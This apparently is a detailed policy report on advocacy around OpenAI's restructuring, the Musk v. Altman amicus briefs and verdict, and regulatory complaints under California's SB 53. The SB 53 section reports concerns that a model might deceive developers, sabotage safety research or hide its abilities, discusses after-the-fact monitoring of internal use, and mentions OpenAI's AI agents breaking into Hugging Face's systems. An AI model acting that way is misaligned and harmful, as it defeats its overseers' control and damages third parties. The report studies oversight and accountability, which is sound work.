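The mission-only rule for safety decisions is better evidence of influence. On 12 May Hedley's group asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that would put the mission above shareholders' interests. On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers still said that directors would balance the two. By September OpenAI had announced that the mission would guide safety decisions, and in October the officials made it a condition that the certificate contain the rule.

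The timing is consistent with the advocates' letter having influenced the clause, and an ordinary public benefit corporation has no such clause. But the officials' version covers only safety and security, and it has a different legal basis. The advocates relied on section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law, while California's memorandum cites section 141(a). Whoever drafted the clause seems to have done so independently, though the idea may have come from the letter or from OpenAI's old operating agreement, which already put the mission first.

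OpenAI's charter is a similar case. According to Not for Private Gain, a lawyer in Jennings's office called its inclusion "one of the key concessions that we got". The advocates had pressed for the charter since April, when OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour it. But the charter had also been on OpenAI's public website for years.

Other terms reflect the officials' own priorities. The first numbered item in California's memorandum is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state. In another, the company commits to keep reducing risks to teenagers. Hedley's group did not raise that subject in its April and May letters, but the two attorneys general raised it themselves in September, after news of deaths linked to ChatGPT.

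#### The word "primacy"

Whitmer also saw a small clue in the wording. He told 80,000 Hours that one of the agreements used the word "primacy", which is not a standard legal term but appears in the advocates' submissions. Not for Private Gain used it repeatedly in April to describe placing the mission above profit. California's memorandum does not use the word, but Delaware's announcement uses it three times, once in describing the first of the aims Jennings had pursued in her review.

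Jennings's staff could have taken the word "primacy" from OpenAI rather than from the advocates. The advocates' May letter quotes a 2023 page from OpenAI's website that says the "primacy of the mission above all" is written into the operating agreement. The staff would have had good reason to study that page and the agreement. Whitmer did not put much weight on the shared word, and said only that it might mean the officials were paying attention.

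### Expertise and political cover

Whitmer thought the advocates had helped by giving busy officials information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves, and by showing that the public would support a firm stand against a rich opponent.

He described his coalition as "adjunct helpers" to the attorneys general's staff. The officials could demand internal documents that the advocates never saw, so the advocates had few new facts to offer about OpenAI. But they could explain why ordinary questions of corporate governance might matter so much in this case. OpenAI was founded on the premise that AGI was coming, and the advocates told the staff that the officials should supervise it with that in mind, whether or not they believed in AGI themselves.

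The way the reviews worked gives some support for this. Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, said that state intervention of this kind "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Officials who mostly deal with hospitals would have had little reason to know about the risks of advanced AI.

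However, Delaware did not rely on volunteers for its legal analysis. Jennings's outside lawyers, from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, supported Owen Lefkon, who directs her office's fraud and consumer protection work, in the talks with OpenAI. California's memorandum also mentions advisers. The advocates' legal arguments were therefore probably less useful than their knowledge of AI, which a law firm or financial adviser would be unlikely to supply.

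It is harder to measure how much political cover the outside pressure provided. Both attorneys general are elected, and each faced a company with enormous resources. In April they heard from Nobel laureates, former OpenAI employees and some of California's best-known foundations. Wiblin's plain-language summary of the April letter reached more than 10 million people on social media, by his estimate. The attorneys general could point to this support and attention if they wanted to resist OpenAI, and it would have made approving the plan quietly harder.

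OpenAI was applying political pressure in the other direction. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that the decision was more political than legal, citing the company's lobbyists and economic importance. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed. Altman later said he had assured Bonta, about two weeks before the agreement, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The prominence of the headquarters promise in the memorandum suggests Bonta's office took the possibility of OpenAI leaving seriously.

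If the advocates mainly offset OpenAI's pressure on the attorneys general, they could have made a real difference without winning anything visibly new. The attorneys general might have accepted a weaker version of the same deal if they had heard only from OpenAI, though no public document shows that they considered one.

### Other pressures

#### Musk

Musk's lawsuit does not seem to have persuaded the attorneys general. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Bonta's office, which had already declined to join the suit, refused in June 2025 to reconsider. But the lawsuit and the takeover bid probably affected OpenAI. Keeping the nonprofit in control weakened Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its mission, and giving the nonprofit special votes made a hostile bid harder. Pressure from Musk therefore explains the May retreat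 at least as well as pressure from the advocates does.

#### Investors

Investors' deadlines explain why OpenAI wanted a settlement in 2025 and help explain which demands failed. Investors had agreed to the final plan in return for the end of the profit caps, according to Obsolete, and OpenAI would otherwise have risked having to repay $26.6 billion. That left little room to keep the caps, but more room to bargain over safety decisions and board appointments. The deadlines gave Bonta and Jennings leverage, and the advocates' letters could have influenced how they used it.

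#### Press coverage and Meta

Delaware said that news coverage prompted its review. News reports also prompted the September 2025 letter in which the officials told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Some of the emphasis on safety in the final terms may therefore be due more to the deaths linked to ChatGPT than to the advocates' arguments about AGI. The effects of coverage and advocacy are hard to separate after April, because the open letter was widely reported.

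Meta's letter is the weakest of the rival explanations. Meta wrote on 12 December 2024, after both reviews had begun, and the final terms do not address its main worry, which according to The Markup was that start-ups would enjoy the tax advantages of a charity until they became profitable.

#### Elections

Electoral incentives are only partly a rival explanation, because if Bonta and Jennings acted for electoral reasons, the advocates may have helped to create those reasons. An attorney general who wants to be re-elected has reason to resist an unpopular deal, but first has to learn that voters or influential groups object to it. Letters from 60 organisations and a widely shared open letter are one way to learn of those objections.

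Many pressures worked in the same direction, so removing one might have changed nothing. Wiblin suggested that something closer to the December plan would have gone through if nobody in civil society had objected. Whitmer was more cautious about his own campaign. He felt it had had a big effect but doubted anyone would ever know how big, and he gave the attorneys general and their staff a lot of the credit. The dates support his caution. The advocates' most plausible contribution is the mission-only rule, though even the evidence for that is limited to timing and resemblance.

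### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be the drafts that OpenAI and the two offices exchanged between late 2024 and October 2025. If a draft from before 12 May 2025 already contained a mission-only rule, the follow-up letter did not cause it. If the rule first appeared in a state's draft later that month, with a staff memo that cited the letter, that would be strong evidence that the letter had influence. Comparing the notices that OpenAI sent to California on 10 and 13 October with the memorandum of 27 October could also show what the state added at the end.

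The minutes of OpenAI's nonprofit board would be better evidence about the company's retreat in May than the states' files. They might show whether the directors discussed the open letter, a warning from an attorney general, or Musk's bid, and in what order. California's case file from early 2024 could show whether Public Citizen's complaint led the attorney general's office to open its investigation.

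Much of this material may stay private, since law enforcement offices can usually withhold investigative files and legal advice. Sworn testimony could reveal some of it. Kolter's account of his committee's two formal requests for a delay came out only at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, and Not For Private Gain called it "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to oversee the company. Lamerdin, Lefkon and OpenAI's negotiators could say much more about the agreements, including whether they read the advocates' letters before or after deciding what to ask for.

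## What the friend-of-the-court briefs in Musk v. Altman achieved

While the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, Musk asked a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop the same restructuring. Three outsiders submitted amicus briefs. She accepted two and refused the third.

| Who filed | When | What the judge was deciding | Position on the restructuring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
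| Encode | 27 December 2024 | Whether to halt the restructuring until trial | Against | Accepted |
| Delaware's attorney general | Around New Year 2025 | Whether to halt the restructuring until trial | None | Accepted |
| Twelve former OpenAI employees | 11 April 2025 | Whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims | Against | Refused |

### The test for a preliminary injunction

On 29 November 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to halt OpenAI's restructuring and forbid several other things, such as agreements that would keep investors from funding its competitors. By then his lawsuit contained 26 claims, and he had added his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board in 2023, as plaintiffs.

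Judges rarely grant such orders, because they give a plaintiff much of what he wants before anyone has tested the evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a plaintiff must show four things:

- he is likely to win at trial;
- without the order, he is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later judgment could not put right;
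- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours him;
- the order is in the public interest.

When deciding whether to grant an injunction, federal courts in California let a strong showing on one requirement make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the law can still get an injunction if the balance of hardship tips sharply his way and he meets the other two requirements. But he always needs at least a fair chance of winning, or questions serious enough to justify a lawsuit. An outsider who proves that the public has a great deal at stake can therefore help a plaintiff only if his claim is already reasonable.

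Encode relied on the fourth requirement, citing a Ninth Circuit decision that the public interest is relevant whenever an injunction would affect people beyond the parties. Both parties had billions of dollars at stake. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" at a hearing in February 2025. An independent group could address the public's interest with more credibility than either party.

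### Encode's argument

Tyler Whitmer, then at the law firm Raines Feldman Littrell, was the lead signatory of Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). The attached seven-page brief supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. Whitmer later co-signed the advocates' letters to the attorneys general.

Encode's brief began with the public's interest in safe AI. It quoted a 2023 statement, signed by Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also cited two opinion polls, including one by the Pew Research Center in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Encode added that a judge did not have to believe in a risk of extinction, because AI was already causing problems such as disinformation and job losses.

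Next, Encode compared the charity's duty to its mission with the balancing of interests that a public benefit corporation requires. It added that under Delaware law the directors of such a company owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Encode also pointed to a little-noticed safeguard. In an October 2022 text message that OpenAI itself had published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power that no board has over ordinary shareholders' equity.

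Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the charity should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that money might have a different role in a world with AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would be built only once. Encode asked what a buyer could offer to compensate the charity if those statements were true.

Most of this evidence came from OpenAI's own website, tax filings and public remarks, which made it hard for the company to dispute. The comparison of duties was the most useful part for a judge, since it depended on statutes rather than forecasts. The polls showed that people worried about AI, but did not show that they thought a charity should control it.

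Two well-known AI researchers backed the brief. Geoffrey Hinton said that letting OpenAI drop its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to others in the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the nonprofit board would be giving up its reason for existing. Encode (2024) published both statements in a press release, not in the brief, so they were more useful for publicity than for persuading the judge.

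Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Microsoft also filed a written opposition, according to a list of court documents published by Law360. The judge accepted the brief anyway. This was a modest success, because acceptance meant only that she was willing to read it, and federal judges in the district have broad discretion over such briefs and tend to accept them.

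### Delaware's brief and California's refusal

Jennings told the judge about Delaware's review of OpenAI in her brief and took no position on the injunction. She wrote that she was examining whether the charity's assets would be lost or impaired, whether any new company would keep to the charitable purpose, whether the directors were meeting their duties and, if the test applied, whether the price and process were entirely fair. If dissatisfied, she wrote, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or go to court herself.

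Musk's lawyers welcomed the review but complained that it came late. *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025) reported their argument that Delaware had already failed as a regulator and could not protect Musk, Zilis or xAI in any case. They were right that Jennings represented the charity's beneficiaries and not its competitors, but that made her a better ally for advocates than Musk was.

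The brief may also have given the judge a reason to hold back, since another official with clear authority was already reviewing the deal, though nothing in the order confirms this. The brief's clearest effect was to make the review public, which showed advocates that Delaware was worth writing to. Hedley's group sent its letter to both attorneys general less than four months later.

Musk named California Attorney General Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to Musk's attempts to add him as a plaintiff. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case, relying partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court.

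Musk and Zilis also applied for relator status. Bonta's office, which doubted Musk's motives, turned them down on 14 April 2025. OpenAI gave the decision to the judge the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Tong, Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the February takeover bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. MLex reported that in June a supervising deputy, Caitlin Noble, told him that the law did not provide for reconsideration and that the office was answering only as a courtesy.

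These refusals did not mean that Bonta approved of the restructuring, which his office continued to investigate. But he was the official advocates most wanted to persuade, and he had publicly questioned the motives of Musk, whose request they had supported.

### The March 2025 order

On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers denied all of Musk's requests. She was unimpressed by the antitrust claims, which xAI had supported mainly with three newspaper articles, but took the claim about the charity more seriously.

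That claim depended on whether Musk's early donations had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) put the donations at about $45 million, although the trial used a figure of $38 million. Musk had no written gift agreement, but he had emails in which Altman and Greg Brockman reassured him about OpenAI's altruistic aims. OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the judge called the question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

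She then made each of the other three requirements depend on whether a trust existed. If one did, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and the balance of hardship would favour Musk. On irreparable harm, she agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit company does serious and lasting damage, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025).

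The judge therefore offered to try the core claim in the autumn of 2025. She did not expect the rest of the case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. She wrote that the reasons for hurrying were "public, not private".

Both sides said they were pleased with the order. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took it to mean that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

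Some AI safety commentators read more into the order. Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the judge had in effect said an injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had standing. On this view, the order was an invitation to the attorneys general, whose standing nobody doubted.

In a footnote, the judge accepted Musk's standing as a donor for the purposes of this motion, but she doubted whether the emails and other early exchanges had created a trust. Her remarks about the public interest applied only if a trust existed. She did not say that a charity always does wrong when it gives up control of a business.

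Even so, Lovely's practical advice was sound. An attorney general could have avoided the problem that kept Musk from getting an injunction. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation already dedicated its assets to charitable purposes, so the attorney general would not have needed to prove anything about Musk's emails.

### Encode's influence on the order

Nothing in the order clearly comes from Encode's brief. When the judge explained why the charity claim mattered to the public, she discussed promises, donations and tax deductions, whereas Encode had written about AI safety, directors' duties and the value of control. The argument about tax deductions came from Musk's lawyers, and she restated their position at the hearing. Hinton had also mentioned OpenAI's tax benefits, but in the press release, not the brief.

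Encode also addressed only one of the four requirements, and Musk failed on a different one. A judge who agreed with Encode that the public needed a charity in control of AGI would still have had to decide whether Musk's donations created a trust.

Encode's brief is more likely to have influenced the decision to hold an early trial, because the judge gave public reasons for it. But Jennings, like Encode, had told the judge that the transaction could affect the public profoundly, and Musk's lawyers had agreed with that part of Jennings's brief. Any judge would also have known that ChatGPT's owner was an important company. Encode may have added a little to her sense of urgency, but nothing in the order shows that it did.

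The early trial did not protect the charity's control either. The date later moved to spring 2026, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The prospect of a trial may still have made OpenAI more willing to compromise. Michael Dorff, the UCLA law professor who later signed the advocates' May letter, thought a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly.

### The former employees' brief

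On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the judge to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy. They described meetings, internal statements and promises to show that OpenAI had presented nonprofit control as central to its mission and used that commitment to recruit them.

One of the former employees, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration saying that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov had concluded that OpenAI's charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company.

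OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain in place, and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov was one of those now at Anthropic, so he had a possible motive to harm a competitor. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. On balance, his financial interest probably makes his account more credible.

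The judge refused the brief in a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

The stage of the case explains much of this. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful. If Musk alleges that Altman promised to keep OpenAI a charity, the judge already assumes that Altman made the promise, so twelve more people who remember similar promises add nothing. Encode had filed while the judge was considering an injunction, when she had to look at evidence and weigh the public interest.

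Courts also have reason to be wary of facts in an amicus brief at any stage of a case because, unlike a witness's testimony, they are not given under oath or tested by cross-examination. The former employees could instead have given sworn statements to Musk's lawyers or testified at trial.

Observers disagreed about whether the judge had treated the two briefs consistently. One argument for treating them differently was that Encode had no inside knowledge and offered a view of the public interest that neither party fully represented, while the employees mostly recounted events and otherwise repeated Musk's arguments. The argument against was that Encode had also relied on facts, including polls and Altman's text message, and that both briefs supported the same conclusion, that a charity should control AGI. The employees' history could also have helped to show how OpenAI understood its purpose.

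The objection has some merit on content, since Encode's brief does not separate policy arguments from factual ones very clearly, but it does not account for the difference in timing. If the employees had filed in December, the judge would have had more reason to accept their brief, although she might still have preferred to hear from them as witnesses. The parties' consent does not explain the different results, because OpenAI and Microsoft had also objected to Encode's brief.

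An advocacy group without first-hand knowledge should wait to file a brief until the court is considering a motion in which the public interest is a factor, and should address only that factor. Insiders can contribute more as witnesses than by filing briefs, though they would then be helping one side directly.

### The trial and the verdict

By April 2026 only a few of Musk's 26 claims were going to trial. OpenAI (2026) listed four against its side: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The judge had dismissed three others because Musk lacked standing to bring them on behalf of the nonprofit.

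The trial began on 27 April. The jury retired to consider claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk sought Altman's removal from the board and a sum, estimated at $134 billion to $150 billion, that would go to OpenAI's charity.

The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, including Stuart Russell, who had endorsed Encode's brief and testified as an expert on AI safety. The judge did not let him use the word "extinction" because she thought it would prejudice the jury, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Encode had put the risk of extinction near the start of its argument about the public interest. A judge may consider that risk when she weighs the public interest, but it is less relevant to a jury deciding what Altman promised Musk.

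On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that its restructuring was lawful, and advocates got no precedent to use against another company. Because the finding was about Musk's own delay, it also leaves open whether another plaintiff could have won on the same facts.

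Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

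*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that a week later Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, and that his antitrust claims might yet lead to a second phase in the trial court. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, intended to ask for permission to appeal before those claims were resolved. OpenAI later wrote on its website that the court had affirmed the verdict, which probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers's decision to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit had probably not ruled by then, because OpenAI mentioned no ruling on appeal there and would have had good reason to publicise a second victory.

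### What the briefs did outside court

A refused brief can still reach the public. Fortune described Markov's accusations on the day Lessig filed the motion, before the judge had seen any reply. Markov's declaration also put an insider's account into a public court file under his own name, unlike an anonymous quotation in the press. But nobody cross-examined him, and the refusal meant that the judge did not rely on what he and his colleagues had written.

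The trial produced much stronger evidence. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors, told the jury about the 2023 decision to dismiss Altman. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Zico Kolter's account of delayed releases came from the same proceedings. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, said that OpenAI had won but that the worst documents about its governance were now permanently public. This evidence came out because of Musk's claims, and he could have demanded it even if no outsider had filed a brief.

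Encode's brief was probably more useful as preparation for the letters to the attorneys general. It contained the argument that control was a priceless asset, the passage from *Oberly v. Kirby* and the warning about OpenAI's promise to assist a safer competitor. All three reappeared in the April letter, which Whitmer and Encode's Nathan Calvin signed. The judge had little use for these points in deciding Musk's motion, but they were directly relevant to the officials who supervised the charity.

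But filing also put the advocates on Musk's side of the case. An amicus has no control over the party it supports, and Musk damaged his own request in February 2025 when he led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets. The judge wrote that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Encode had filed more than six weeks earlier and could not have known about the bid.

Both Musk and OpenAI had something to gain from making the critics look like Musk's supporters. After California turned Musk down in April, one of his lawyers cited the former employees and the coalition of charities and unions as having joined Musk in opposing the conversion. The coalition had petitioned Bonta separately and was not part of the lawsuit. A month later, OpenAI told Bonta that Musk was already litigating some of the coalition's legal arguments.

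OpenAI later cited Encode's part in the lawsuit as its reason for subpoenaing the group. There is less evidence that being associated with the lawsuit hurt advocates with the attorneys general. Bonta met the coalition in May 2025, and the final agreements contain several terms Encode had asked for.

Encode had tried to limit its association with Musk. It told the court that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody outside Encode and its lawyers had paid for it, and it did not address Musk's antitrust claims. Jennings went further by supporting neither side. Encode could have done the same and set out the public interest without endorsing Musk's motion. That would have weakened the charge that it was working for him, and Encode would have lost very little, since the injunction failed anyway.

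## Whether complaints to regulators lead to enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, publicly accused the company of breaking SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which had been in force for about five weeks. Only the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under the law, and by early December he was not known to have acted on the accusation. He sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws and after the company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

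### What the Midas Project alleged

SB 53 lets developers choose what goes into their safety frameworks, but it requires them to follow those frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought this set a very low bar, which made a breach "especially embarrassing" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

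His group's allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which assigns levels to dangerous capabilities. A model at that level removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help.

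The rating was a precaution. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

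OpenAI had prepared safeguards against people misusing the model, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users. The Midas Project's complaint instead concerned the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The group said the framework required safeguards against such misalignment once a model was rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

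### Two readings of the framework

OpenAI replied that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model. In a note in the safety report, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could seem to require the safeguards whenever OpenAI internally used a model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

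If a High rating is enough, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It monitored its staff's use of the model but reviewed the activity only afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework requires.

If autonomy is also necessary, the answer depends on an ability that OpenAI had no robust way to measure, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The other evidence in its safety report was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

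OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. But it assumed that the model fell short on autonomy even though it was unsure how to measure it. In cybersecurity, it was unsure whether the model had reached the High level and made the more cautious assumption that it had.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be blaming its criteria to avoid admitting that it had neither followed nor updated its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

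The timing supports the critics, because SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework and OpenAI could have published the narrower rule before releasing the model. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework but had not updated it by September 2026.

The allegation was serious enough to investigate, but a court might have sided with OpenAI. Judges are reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule, and SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. California would also have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February, since OpenAI did not publish a separate framework for regulatory purposes until May.

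### California's response

The Midas Project made its accusation publicly, and Nolan did not report that it also filed a formal complaint with Attorney General Bonta, who could open an investigation without one. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The office was already preparing to enforce California's AI laws. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that in late 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". It would have needed such people to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but may not have had them by February.

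The potential fine was small for OpenAI, which was worth more than $850 billion by mid-2026. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). A ruling would have mattered more as a precedent for how strictly courts would read developers' frameworks. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, companies could write vague promises and explain later what they meant. A ruling against OpenAI might encourage companies to promise less, since SB 53 lets them decide most of what their frameworks say.

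### A second allegation in September

The Midas Project accused OpenAI again in September 2026, this time of at least three violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the new allegation was based on the framework OpenAI had published in May. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

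- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

For each of these, OpenAI was to assign the model a tier from one to three, which would determine the precautions the company had to take. But the safety reports for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, did not mention any tiers.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the May document as explaining how its practices met particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which the older framework covers, but less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't include an assessment of that risk.

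This allegation was easier to check than the one in February because an official would only have to compare OpenAI's promises with its reports and ask the company whether it had assigned tiers privately, rather than measure a model's autonomy. At one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. California is not known to have acted on this allegation either.

### Earlier complaints to federal agencies

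Two earlier complaints about OpenAI had gone to federal agencies. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had opened an investigation.

The FTC did not say publicly that the complaint had prompted the investigation. Its questions, as the Post described them, overlapped with parts of the complaint but were largely about a leak of users' data and false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. The FTC did not stop any releases, and the investigation is not known to have led to charges.

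In July 2024 the Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and protects people who report wrongdoing to it. They said OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from warning regulators, partly by making them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the terms that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. The SEC is not known to have taken action.

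The whistleblowers had an advantage over most advocates because they could give the agency contracts that outsiders had never seen. SB 53 has since allowed some AI employees to sue on their own to enforce its whistleblower protections, although Regulatory Oversight notes that they can obtain only court orders and lawyers' fees.

### State and federal action in 2026

Officials became much more active in 2026, mostly in response to harm that had already happened.

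| Action | Date | Subject | Likely trigger | Known link to advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida sues OpenAI and Altman | 1 June | Deception and dangerous products | Harm to users and a mass shooting | None direct; uses evidence from Musk's trial |
| At least eight states sue OpenAI | By October | ChatGPT's effects on children and adults | Harm to users | None known |
| FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Confirmed in October | Possible consumer protection violations | Not stated | None known |
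| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Unsafe testing and misleading statements | The intrusion into Hugging Face | Quotes current and former employees |

#### Florida

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI. He accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding its risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state sought damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and Uthmeier wanted the court to hold Altman personally liable.

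A month earlier, Florida prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, mentions this investigation and the risks to children but does not credit an advocacy group's complaint.

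Uthmeier did use material from the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman's private notes about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, citing press reports of the *Musk v. Altman* trial. It also describes the December 2024 proposal and the end of the profit caps. Florida was using evidence from the trial against OpenAI two weeks after Musk lost, though only as background to a case about ChatGPT's safety for users.

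He also sued OpenAI's nonprofit, arguing that it governed the organisation and was responsible for its safety mission. The advocates had fought to keep the nonprofit in charge, and that authority gave Florida a reason to sue it. If Florida wins, some of the cost could be paid from charitable assets.

#### The eight states and the Federal Trade Commission

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California sued, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They alleged that ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, whereas SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes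 that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

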